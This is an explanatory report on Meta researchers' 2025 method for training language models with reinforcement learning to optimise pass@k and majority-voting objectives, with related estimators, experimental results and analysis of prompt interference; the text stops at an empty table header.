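# Rémi Munos and colleagues at Meta on training language models for inference-time objectives

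## What problem were Munos and his colleagues trying to solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, and rely on it most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. The usual training scores each answer by itself, but people who use the finished model often sample several answers to the same question and keep the one that passes a test or the one that turns up most often.

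In March 2025, four researchers at Meta, which develops the Llama language models, published a way of training a model for this kind of use. Their method, described in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), scores a group of answers together during training, using the same rule that will pick the final answer once the model is in use. "Inference time" is the stage after training, when the model's weights no longer change and people ask it questions.

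### One answer against eight

Suppose model A always solves the first of two prompts and never solves the second, while model B solves each with probability 0.4. Someone who wants a single answer to each prompt should choose A, which gets 50% right on average, compared with 40% for B.

If each model can give eight answers per prompt, and there is some way to recognise a correct one, Model A still solves only one of the two prompts because it has no chance on the other. Model B fails on a prompt only if all eight answers are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. It therefore solves 98.3% of prompts, nearly twice Model A's 50%, even though it does worse when each model gives only one answer.

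The solve rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is correct. A model's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is single-answer accuracy.

Standard training maximises pass@1, so a gain of ten percentage points in solve rate counts the same whatever the starting rate. Under pass@8, raising a prompt's solve rate from 0.4 to 0.5 increases its score only from 98.3% to 99.6%, while raising another's from 0 to 0.1 increases its score from 0% to 57%. A developer who knows that users will draw eight answers would want training to prioritise the second prompt, but the standard objective gives both gains equal weight.

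On any single prompt, a higher solve rate also means a higher pass@k, and a model that solved every prompt on the first try would be best by both measures. The two goals conflict when progress on one prompt comes at the expense of another, or when training stops well short of perfection, as it does in practice. Tang and colleagues grant that training a model without regard to how it will later be used avoids specialising it too early, but such a model may not benefit fully from an inference-time procedure its developers could have foreseen.

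### How a language model learns from scores

In reinforcement learning, a language model is treated as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The reward r is the score an answer receives. In early work on chat models, the reward represented human preference. For mathematics and code, it can come from a verifier, which checks answers automatically, for example by running unit tests on a program or comparing an answer with a known result.

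The aim of standard training is to raise the average reward of single answers. A difficulty is that nobody can differentiate through a verifier, which returns only "right" or "wrong". The policy gradient gets round this. Since the average reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, only the probabilities depend on the model's weights θ, and a little calculus turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

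$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more probable. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The algorithm that samples answers and follows this formula is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Estimates of this kind are noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, multiplies the answer's update, so a positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. If a model solves a prompt nine times in ten, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a baseline of 0.9 gives a correct answer an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. Subtracting a baseline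 doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, which makes the extra term average to zero.

The baseline for an answer must not depend on that answer. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that the obvious choice, the mean reward of the whole batch, breaks this rule because it includes the answer's own reward. The gradient estimate is then biased, meaning that its average over many batches no longer equals the true gradient. They distinguish bias from centring, which requires the advantages in every batch to sum to zero, so that there is no overall push up or down. When each answer is rewarded separately, averaging over only the other answers makes the estimate unbiased and the advantages centred, but achieving both takes more care when rewards depend on a whole group.

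Two more elaborate algorithms are the most widely used in practice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) reuses answers from a slightly older version of the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in Tang and colleagues' experiments. It also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

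Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and keeps PPO's limits on the ratio. GRPO already samples the multiple answers per prompt that a group score would need, but it rewards each answer separately.

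The last of the basic tools is the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policy from its starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the new policy π and the original π_ref agree, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Tang and colleagues leave that penalty out of their formulas and use the KL divergence mainly to compare methods. One method is more "KL-efficient" than another if it reaches the same score with a smaller divergence from the original model.

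### Pass@k and majority voting

Write r₁, …, r_k for the rewards of k independent answers to one prompt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best reward in the group is 1 as soon as any answer is correct, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)\big] = 1-(1-p)^k$$

for a prompt with solve rate p, and the average of this quantity over prompts for a whole benchmark. (Tang and colleagues score wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which changes the scale and nothing else.) Nobody observes p directly, so evaluators draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among the n contains at least one of them:

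$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 3 of 20 draws gets an estimated pass@8 of 0.81.

Majority voting submits a single answer. It assumes that each output splits into a chain of reasoning c and a final answer a, as a worked solution in mathematics does. The procedure discards the reasoning, counts the final answers, and submits the most common one, breaking ties at random. Its expected reward is

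$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(\mathrm{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_k)) \,\big]$$

This number depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on the solve rate. Suppose again that p is 0.4 and k is 8. If the wrong answers are spread over many different values, the correct one will usually win the vote. If they are all the same, the correct answer wins only about 29% of the time, compared with 40% for a single draw, and taking more samples lowers its chance further. Voting can never beat pass@k, because a correct answer has to be in the group before it can win.

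Pass@k reflects real use only when something can pick out the correct answer afterwards, such as a test suite that runs each program or a contest that accepts repeated submissions. Without such a verifier, the user has eight answers and no way to choose between them, so a high pass@k is of little help. Voting needs no verifier at the time of use, though training for it requires known answers to compute the reward. It also needs short answers that a computer can compare. It doesn't work for programs, because two correct ones almost never match character for character. Tang and colleagues chose these two procedures because neither requires a second model. They left out the common alternative, in which a separately trained reward model ranks the k answers, but noted that pass@k approximates it when the reward model is good.

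### The authors

When the paper was published, Yunhao Tang worked at Meta GenAI, and Kunhao Zheng, Gabriel Synnaeve and Rémi Munos worked at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. The paper lists Tang, Zheng and Munos as equal contributors. Tang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Tang, who had developed the early recipes for reinforcement learning on the Llama models, later studied reasoning at the French company Mistral and had joined Anthropic's pre-training team by mid-2026.

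Munos's background is in reinforcement learning theory. He defended a doctorate on the subject in 1997, became a research director at the French institute Inria, and later headed DeepMind's Paris laboratory, according to ActuIA's profile *Rémi Munos*. He also contributed to MoGo, a program that plays Go, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Rémi Munos*. The 173 publications in ML Anthology's list *Munos, Remi* include many on bandits, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and many on distributional reinforcement learning. Distributional methods predict the whole distribution of possible rewards, whereas ordinary methods predict the average. They are closely related to this report's subject because pass@k depends on the upper end of the reward distribution, and less and less on its mean as k grows.

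Munos's best-known work on language models before he moved to Meta is probably *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (ICML 2024), which Tang co-authored. It treats human preference as a game between two policies and looks for a policy whose answers would be preferred to any other policy's at least half the time.

### Forerunners and contemporaries

Researchers were optimising the best of several tries before they applied the idea to language models. Sotetsu Koyamada, Paavo Parmas and two colleagues derived the gradient of that objective in *Emergence of exploration in policy gradient reinforcement learning via resetting* (2023). Takashiro and colleagues, who include Parmas, credit them with being first. The dates support this, since the 2023 preprint's successor, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026), traces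 an early draft to 2022. The formula Koyamada and colleagues derived gives every answer in a group the same multiplier, the group's best reward. Tang and colleagues start from the same kind of expression, then reduce its noise by comparing the group's score with and without each answer.

Nishimori and colleagues also had a different purpose. They want an agent to explore while it is still unsure what its actions are worth. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two options, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1, and the probability that it is the second is 0.75. With one try, the best policy always takes the second option, for an average reward of 0.75. With two tries, when only the better result counts, the best policy takes the second option three-quarters of the time, and the average rises to 0.81. Mixing helps because the agent does not know which option has the reward.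 There is no such uncertainty when a verifier scores mathematics or code, and once the rewards in this example are fixed, the best policy is again to choose the winner every time.

Two groups at Google identified the same mismatch between training and use in December 2024. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model for "best-of-N" sampling, in which a verifier selects one of N answers. Their general method allows the verifier's score to differ from the true reward, so the model can learn to work with a verifier that makes mistakes. When the score and the reward are the same right-or-wrong check, the goal becomes pass@N, and the gradient depends explicitly on how often the model fails. For N = 8, correct answers have a weight of about 6.7 on a prompt that the model fails nine times in ten, and less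 than a millionth on one that it fails one time in ten. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, their methods raised the pass@32 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 60.0% to 67.0%. When the verifier had to choose one of the 32 answers, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. The gap between 67.0% and 30.8% is a reasonable measure of how much pass@k depends on a perfect verifier.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) work with human preferences, where no answer is simply correct. They aim to maximise the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answer beats the original model's after both have gone through the same selection procedure. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training can reach the optimum if the reward is first transformed suitably. In practice, they replace each answer's score with the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that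 it beats, transform this number to suit the selection procedure, and then train as usual. This improved win rates by up to 3–8%. Without a selection procedure, their objective reduces to one that Munos had helped develop at DeepMind.

Tang and colleagues use a more direct method than either Google group. They leave the verifier's reward unchanged and modify only the advantage. Their derivation holds for any function that turns k answers into one score, including pass@k and majority voting. Neither Chow and colleagues nor Balashankar and colleagues had trained for majority voting.

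## How can a model be trained for the best of several answers?

Training for a group's score requires some way to work out how much each answer contributed to it.

### From a group score to a gradient

Tang and colleagues start with a function f that turns k answers into one score. For pass@k, f is the highest reward in the group, and for majority voting it is the reward of the winning answer. Training maximises the k-sample objective

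$$J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y_1,\dots,y_k)\big]$$

The answers are independent draws, so the probability of the group is the product of k individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The calculus behind REINFORCE then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(y_1,\dots,y_k)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)\Big]$$

The variance of this estimate grows in proportion to k. When a prompt is so easy that all eight answers are nearly always right, the group's score is nearly always 1, so there is almost nothing to learn and the true gradient is close to zero. But the estimate is still the sum of eight random directions, each multiplied by 1. In standard training, the update averages over the answers, so extra answers reduce the noise.

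The remedy is to give each answer its own baseline. Write y₋ᵢ for the group without answer i. The leave-one-out estimator scores those k − 1 answers by the same rule and subtracts the result:

$$A_i = f(y_1,\dots,y_k) - f(y_{-i})$$

The advantage of answer i is now the score with that answer minus the score without it. On the easy prompt, removing any one answer leaves the score at 1, so every advantage is zero and the noise disappears.

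Lemma 1 in the paper shows that this estimator is unbiased. When the other k − 1 answers are held fixed, the baseline f(y₋ᵢ) is a constant, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, as in standard training. This is true for any f that can score k − 1 answers as well as k.

### Which groups teach the model something

Under pass@k, removing an answer lowers the group's score only if that answer had a higher reward than all the others. That answer's advantage is its lead over the second best, and the others get zero. Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give advantages of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.

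With right-or-wrong rewards, a lead exists only when exactly one answer is correct. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, express this condition for rewards of 1 and 0 as

$$A_i = r_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-r_j)$$

Suppose k is 4 and, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If only one answer is correct, the group scores 1 with it and −1 without it, so that answer has an advantage of 2 and the other three have 0. If two answers are correct, removing either still leaves the other, so all four advantages are 0. The mean policy gradient, the standard method that Tang and colleagues compare with theirs, still updates the model in this case because it measures each reward against the group's mean of 0, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

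The probability that a group gives any signal is therefore the probability of exactly one correct answer:

$$k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The pass@k method learns only from groups in which exactly one of the k answers is correct, which happens most often when the solve rate p is 1/k. Standard training learns from any group that contains both correct and wrong answers. For k = 8 and p = 1/8, the pass@8 method learns from 39% of groups and standard training from 66%. On a very hard prompt, with p = 0.01, the figures are 7% and 8%, so the two methods learn from almost the same groups. At p = 0.5 they are 3% and 99%, so the pass@8 method makes no use of nearly all the groups that standard training learns from.

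Much of this lack of signal comes from the objective itself. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that the exact pass@k gradient is the gradient of single-answer accuracy multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 8 and p = 0.5, that factor is only 0.06. But the leave-one-out estimator produces this small average gradient through rare, full-sized updates.

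Ousherovitch and Tewari use a steadier method. They multiply the ordinary GRPO advantage by the factor, so a group with two correct answers still contributes a little. They apply the factor after GRPO has divided by the group's standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it. In practice, the solve rate must be estimated from the same few sampled answers, which can introduce bias because each answer helps to set its own multiplier. Thrampoulidis and colleagues avoid this by estimating the factor for each answer from the other answers only.

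### The centred estimator and its real target

Leave-one-out advantages for pass@k are never negative, so a wrong answer loses probability only indirectly, when a correct one gains it. Tang and colleagues' centred estimator also subtracts the group's average advantage. Advantages of 2, 0, 0, 0 become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, and advantages that are all zero stay at zero. Standard training with the group's mean reward as its baseline would produce the same 1.5 and −0.5. So when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the centred estimator is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to standard training on only the groups with exactly one correct answer.

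Tang and colleagues call this variant "biased", because the average it subtracts depends on the very answer whose update it adjusts. Lemma 2 identifies the objective that it does optimise. The full group's score appears both in Aᵢ and in the average advantage Ā, so it cancels:

$$A_i-\bar A = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(y_{-j}) - f(y_{-i})$$

The last term does not depend on yᵢ and contributes nothing on average. What remains is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of

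$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(y_{-j})\Big]$$

which is the average score of the k smaller groups that each lack one answer.

Because the answers are drawn independently from one policy, each smaller group has the same expected score as a fresh group of k − 1 answers. The centred estimator is therefore biased for the k-sample objective but unbiased for the (k − 1)-sample objective, so a run with k = 8 trains for pass@7. The two targets are close when k is large. At a solve rate of 0.1, for example, pass@7 is 52% and pass@8 is 57%. With k = 2, the centred estimator trains for pass@1, so it no longer optimises for a group of answers.

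The paper's appendix extends the idea by leaving out p answers at a time (here p is a count, not the solve rate). The baseline for answer i is then the average score of all groups of k − p answers that exclude it. After centring, the same cancellation leaves the average score over all groups of that size, so the estimator trains for the (k − p)-sample objective. With eight answers, leaving out two trains for pass@6, and leaving out seven recovers standard training because each group is a single answer.

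Tang and colleagues also describe softmax objectives, which use a smooth function instead of picking the single best answer. A second correct answer then still raises the score, so its advantage does not drop to exactly zero.

### Majority voting

For majority voting, an answer matters if removing it would change the result. Suppose each of five answers counts as one vote, all the wrong answers agree, and a tie earns 0, the average reward of a random choice between +1 and −1. If the correct answer leads 3 to 2, removing one correct vote produces a tie, so each correct vote has an advantage of 1. Removing a wrong vote changes nothing, so each wrong vote has an advantage of 0. At 4 to 1, removing any one vote leaves the result unchanged, so all five advantages are 0.

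If the correct answer trails by 2 votes to 3, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and each correct one gets 0. Unlike pass@k, voting can therefore lower the probability of wrong answers directly, even without centring. The advantage multiplies the gradient for the whole output, so the reasoning that led to a decisive vote becomes more or less likely along with the vote. When the correct answer leads by 3 votes to 2, centring changes the advantages to 0.4 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. By the argument from Lemma 2, centring trains the model for a vote among four answers.

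Ousherovitch and Tewari use a different method and also find that training concentrates on close votes. They approximate winning as getting at least a fixed number of votes, then differentiate the probability of reaching that number. When the threshold is three votes out of five, the resulting weight is 1.9 at a solve rate of 0.5 and 0.24 at either 0.1 or 0.9. A model that rarely answers correctly would learn almost nothing from this rule, so they lower the threshold when the wrong votes are split among enough answers that a few correct votes could win.

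### Use inside PPO

None of this requires a new training algorithm. In PPO, the only change is that the number computed from the group replaces the answer's reward, Rᵢ, and the advantage becomes Rᵢ − V(x), where V(x) is the value model's prediction for the prompt. Subtracting V(x) brings the average advantage over many groups close to zero, but the advantages within each group need not sum to zero.

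### More answers than the target needs

The leave-one-out and centred estimators tie the target to the number of answers sampled. Eight answers train for pass@8 or pass@7, and a developer who wants pass@2 has to work with groups of two or three. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, removed this restriction two months after Tang and colleagues' paper appeared. Their method, PKPO, samples n answers, considers every subset I of k answers, and adds up what answer i contributes to the subsets that contain it:

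$$s_i=\binom{n}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{|I|=k\\ i\in I}}\Big(\max_{j\in I} r_j-\max_{j\in I\setminus\{i\}} r_j\Big)$$

If n equals k, there is only one subset, and the formula reduces to Tang and colleagues' leave-one-out advantage. If n is 4, k is 2 and two answers are correct, each correct answer scores 2 more than each wrong one and the same as the other correct one, so its advantage is (2 + 2 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The same four answers gave no signal when k was 4. A computer can sort the rewards and count the subsets in which each answer has the highest reward, without listing them.

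Averaging over subsets also reduces the variance, though the benefit shrinks as k approaches n because there are fewer subsets to average. Walder and Karkhanis compared the methods with 16 answers per prompt, so the leave-one-out estimator could only optimize pass@16. On the MATH benchmark, Google's Gemma 2 9B model reached a pass@16 of 42.6% after standard training, 44.8% with the leave-one-out estimator and 48.4% with PKPO optimizing pass@8. PKPO presumably did better because its gradient was less noisy, as Walder and Karkhanis suggest. The gap was much wider on an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles, where the three methods reached 8%, 10% and 45%.

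Developers can choose k freely, so they can also change it during a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and with k = 1 after that, which raised pass@k for larger k without lowering pass@1.

### Centring without bias

PKPO kept one weakness of the leave-one-out estimator. As Takashiro and colleagues point out, PKPO's advantages are never negative, because adding an answer to a group can't lower the group's best reward. Each update makes the answers that did well more likely but never directly makes those that did badly less likely, and the constant positive offset in the advantages adds noise.

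Takashiro and colleagues correct the advantage of each answer i by subtracting a baseline computed from the other answers. Averaging the other answers' original advantages would introduce bias, because those advantages depend on answer i. They therefore recompute the other advantages without answer i and average those. They call this a leave-two-out baseline, since each term leaves out both answer i and the answer under evaluation. This baseline is independent of answer i, and the corrected advantages sum to zero in every batch.

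The method, MaxPO, simplifies to comparing two averages for each of B sampled answers. With a target of K, uᵢ is the average best reward over all groups of K that include answer i, and vᵢ is the average over all groups of K that exclude it. The gradient estimate multiplies the advantage, uᵢ − vᵢ, by K/B. Takashiro and colleagues tested MaxPO on a simulated choice among options with known rewards, where they could compute the true gradient. As they averaged over more batches, the errors of PKPO and MaxPO kept shrinking, while the error of the obvious correction levelled off.

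The table compares the four estimators on a group of four answers with rewards of +1 and −1. The MaxPO entries include the factor K/B.

| Estimator | Target | One correct: advantage of the correct answer / each wrong one | Two correct: advantage of each correct answer / each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | pass@4 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Centred | pass@3 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| PKPO, k = 2 | pass@2 | 1 / 0 | 0.67 / 0 |
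| MaxPO, K = 2 | pass@2 | 1 / −0.33 | 0.33 / −0.33 |

MaxPO contains Tang and colleagues' centred estimator as a special case. Neither paper includes this derivation, but it follows directly from their definitions. Set B = k and K = k − 1. The only group of k − 1 answers that excludes answer i is y₋ᵢ, so vᵢ = f(y₋ᵢ). The groups that include answer i are those that lack some other answer j, so uᵢ is the average of f(y₋ⱼ) over the k − 1 other answers. Multiplying by K/B gives

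$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,(u_i-v_i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(y_{-j})-f(y_{-i})=A_i-\bar A$$

The estimator that Tang and colleagues called biased therefore already had both properties that Takashiro and colleagues wanted, if one takes pass@(k − 1) as its target. This is the largest target MaxPO allows with k answers, since it needs at least one more answer than its target. With eight answers and a solve rate of 0.5, only 3% of groups produce an update when the target is 7, compared with 96% when it is 2.

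Takashiro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems from MATH and the school-level set GSM8K, with eight answers per problem and K = 2 for both. At the end of training, a proxy for the variance of the Llama model's gradient was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO. They computed the proxy from running averages that the optimiser already keeps, because measuring the variance directly would take too much computation.

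Takashiro and colleagues then drew 1,024 answers to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@256 rose from 70.6% with PKPO to 74.3% with MaxPO for Qwen, and from 63.5% to 65.0% for Llama. The Llama gain is small, and their table of results doesn't include the spread across training runs. The variance measurement, which they repeated with three random seeds, is therefore firmer evidence for centring. MaxPO also recovered much of the single-answer accuracy that PKPO had lost relative to GRPO. Qwen's pass@1 was 40.7% with GRPO, 37.2% with PKPO and 39.9% with MaxPO, and Llama's was 22.4%, 20.1% and 21.8%.

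## What did the experiments find, and why did single-answer accuracy fall?

Training for pass@k made a large difference on programming problems and a small one on mathematics problems. Tang and colleagues ran both sets of experiments on Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. Current models solve far more of these problems, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but are a poor measure of what language models can now do.

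### Mathematics

The mathematics experiments trained models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on MATH, using four answers per problem. During training, the new estimators reached a slightly higher pass@4 than the mean policy gradient. The gain came mostly from hard problems, where pass@4 has the most room to improve.

Most of this small lead disappeared on the test problems, which the models had not trained on. With four answers per problem, as in training, the new estimators did little or no better than the baseline. The baseline fell behind only with 16 or 64 answers. This may be because standard training makes a model repeat the solutions it already tends to produce, so extra answers add less. Four answers may be too few for this repetition to matter.

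The 70B model showed no clear gain. It already solved about 90% of the problems, so it had very little to learn from with a pass@4 estimator, which uses only groups with exactly one correct answer. At a 90% solve rate, 0.4% of groups of four meet that condition, while 34% contain the mix of right and wrong answers that standard training needs. Under either method, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

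Harder problems should therefore suit the method better, and pass@4 did improve clearly on HARP, a collection of problems from US mathematics competitions. But Tang and colleagues measured this only on the training problems, so the result shows that the estimator can raise its own objective when there is room to do so, but is not evidence that the model got better at unseen problems.

The results for majority voting were weaker still. The leave-one-out estimator did better than the mean policy gradient in training but slightly worse on the test set, so the test results give no reason to prefer the more complicated objective. The two methods should perform similarly on many problems, because once the correct answer is already the most common one, making it more likely improves both the vote and single-answer accuracy.

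Which method looks better also depends on whether they are compared by update or by KL divergence from the original model. At the same KL divergence, the new estimators gained more than the baseline, but each update changed the model less. This is unsurprising, because a group whose advantages are all zero takes as much compute to sample as any other but doesn't change the model. A developer with a fixed amount of compute will care about progress per update, while one who wants to preserve the model's other abilities will care more about progress per unit of KL, although KL divergence is only a rough guide to whether those abilities survive.

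### Code

For code, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, on 12,275 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems. They sampled eight programs per problem and checked them with tests. The paper's main text gives the length of training as 6,400 updates and its appendix gives 8,000. These are the scores on the CodeContests test set, in percent:

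| Training method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean policy gradient | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| PPO, mean objective | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO, centred estimator | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Leave-one-out training scored 5.6 percentage points lower at pass@1 than the standard mean policy gradient, but 12.0 points higher at pass@100. Under PPO, the centred estimator scored 2.3 points lower at pass@1 and 15.2 higher at pass@100. In both comparisons, ten programs from the model trained for groups solved more problems than a hundred from the model trained on single answers. Going from ten programs to a hundred added 10.1 points for leave-one-out training but only 4.7 for the mean policy gradient.

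The gain was weaker for the 8B model, for which the paper has only training curves. It was probably weaker because the model solved so few problems. When solve rates are very low, the two methods learn from almost the same groups.

Tang and colleagues also tested their models on TACO, another collection of programming problems, with five levels of difficulty. Single-answer accuracy fell less consistently there. On the easy level, PPO with the leave-one-out estimator had a slightly higher pass@1 than PPO with the mean objective, 28.0% against 27.5%. Pass@1 also did not fall in some PPO comparisons on TACO's hard level and on the CodeContests validation set.

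These exceptions matter because the paper's tables have no error bars. The CodeContests test set has 165 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about four points. Testing every model on the same problems reduces that uncertainty in comparisons between models, but results also vary with the random seed used in training, and the tables don't show how much. The gains of 12 and 15 points at pass@100 are probably too large to be chance. The loss of 5.6 points at pass@1 is probably real too, but the loss of 2.3 points under PPO could easily be noise.

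### A fall compared with what?

The tables also don't include the model's scores before training, so a lower pass@1 could mean either that training for pass@k made the model worse or that it improved the model less than standard training did.

In earlier work from the same Meta laboratory, *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) tested the untrained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same 165 problems with the same sampling settings. It scored 16.7% at pass@1 and 48.9% at pass@100, which gives an approximate starting point. Compared with these scores, every method in the table improved single-answer accuracy, but leave-one-out improved it less, to 20.6%, while the mean policy gradient reached 26.2%. Pass@100 did fall under standard training, by about nine points to 39.8%, while leave-one-out raised it by three.

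The two papers may have used different prompts. Zheng and colleagues tried 63 combinations of extra instructions, such as asking the model to reflect on the problem or to write a naive solution, and found that pass@100 ranged from 43.5% to 54.1%. Leave-one-out's 51.8% is within that range, so its three-point gain over the untrained model may come from the prompt. The mean policy gradient's 39.8% is below the range, so its loss is much more likely to be real. None of the prompts in their summary table raised the untrained model's pass@1 above 16.8%, so all four methods probably did improve pass@1.

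The scores also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. They come from a temperature of 1.0, which suits someone drawing a hundred programs, but someone who wanted a single program would usually choose a lower one. At 0.2, Zheng and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 23.2% for the untrained model, higher than either model trained for groups achieved at 1.0. Standard training may therefore raise pass@1 partly by making likely answers even more likely, which a user could also do by turning the temperature down. It is unknown how much of the gap between the methods would remain at low temperature.

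Standard training does not always reduce what a model can do with many samples. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train the same 70B model to repair its programs after seeing which tests had failed, with up to three attempts per problem. The reward did not depend on a group of independent answers. With a budget of three programs, the solve rate on the CodeContests test set rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. With a budget of 100, from which the model could submit ten, it rose from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues interpret the smaller gain with 100 programs as further evidence that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. The KL penalty in their reward and the chance to repair failed programs may help explain why the score still rose.

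### Why prompts compete

On a single prompt, training for pass@k can't lower pass@1, at least for a small enough step along the exact gradient. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to training on many prompts at once. They write the pass@k gradient as an average over prompts x:

$$\nabla J_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(x)\,\nabla p(x)\big],\qquad w_k(x)=k\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}$$

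Here ∇p(x) is the direction that raises the solve rate on prompt x, and w_k is the weight that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived. The weight is never negative, so pass@k training is never designed to lower the solve rate on any prompt. It changes how much each prompt counts. Under pass@1, every prompt has a weight of 1. For k = 8, the weight is 5.6 at a solve rate of 0.05 and 0.06 at 0.5, so the harder prompt counts about 90 times as much. For k = 2, it counts only 1.9 times as much.

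All the prompts share one set of model weights, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. To measure it, they give each prompt an agreement score a(x), the inner product of its own gradient ∇p(x) with the overall pass@1 gradient ∇J₁. A positive score means that learning this prompt also raises average accuracy, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The relation between the two objectives is then

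$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

If every weight is 1, the right-hand side is the squared length of ∇J₁, which can't be negative. With unequal weights, it is negative only if the heavily weighted prompts have negative scores that outweigh the rest. A small step that improves pass@k then lowers pass@1. Hard prompts alone are not enough to cause this, because if learning them also helps with the others, the same step improves both pass@k and pass@1.

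Barakat and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a toy model that chooses between two answers. Its two prompts, one easy and one hard, look almost the same but have opposite correct answers, and its initial solve rates on them are about 0.86 and 0.10. Pass@10 training gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.9 and the easy one practically none. One large training step roughly doubles the solve rate on the hard prompt but lowers the rate on the easy prompt by a larger amount, to about 0.7. Averaged over the two prompts, pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46.

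To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers computed gradients for two reasoning models on MATH problems, keeping only very easy and very hard ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 627 problems were easy and 29 were hard. The average agreement score was positive when all problems counted equally and negative under the pass@k weights, so 29 problems were enough to reverse the direction of training. An 8B Llama model showed the same reversal, with 86 hard problems and 464 easy ones. The test was deliberately severe, because leaving out problems of medium difficulty removed many that might have had the opposite effect. The gradients also covered only the model's final hidden layer.

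In a more realistic experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs, each with 2,000 MATH problems and 500 updates. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added parameters. At intervals, they drew 32 answers to each of 500 held-out problems and measured the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

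| Update | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
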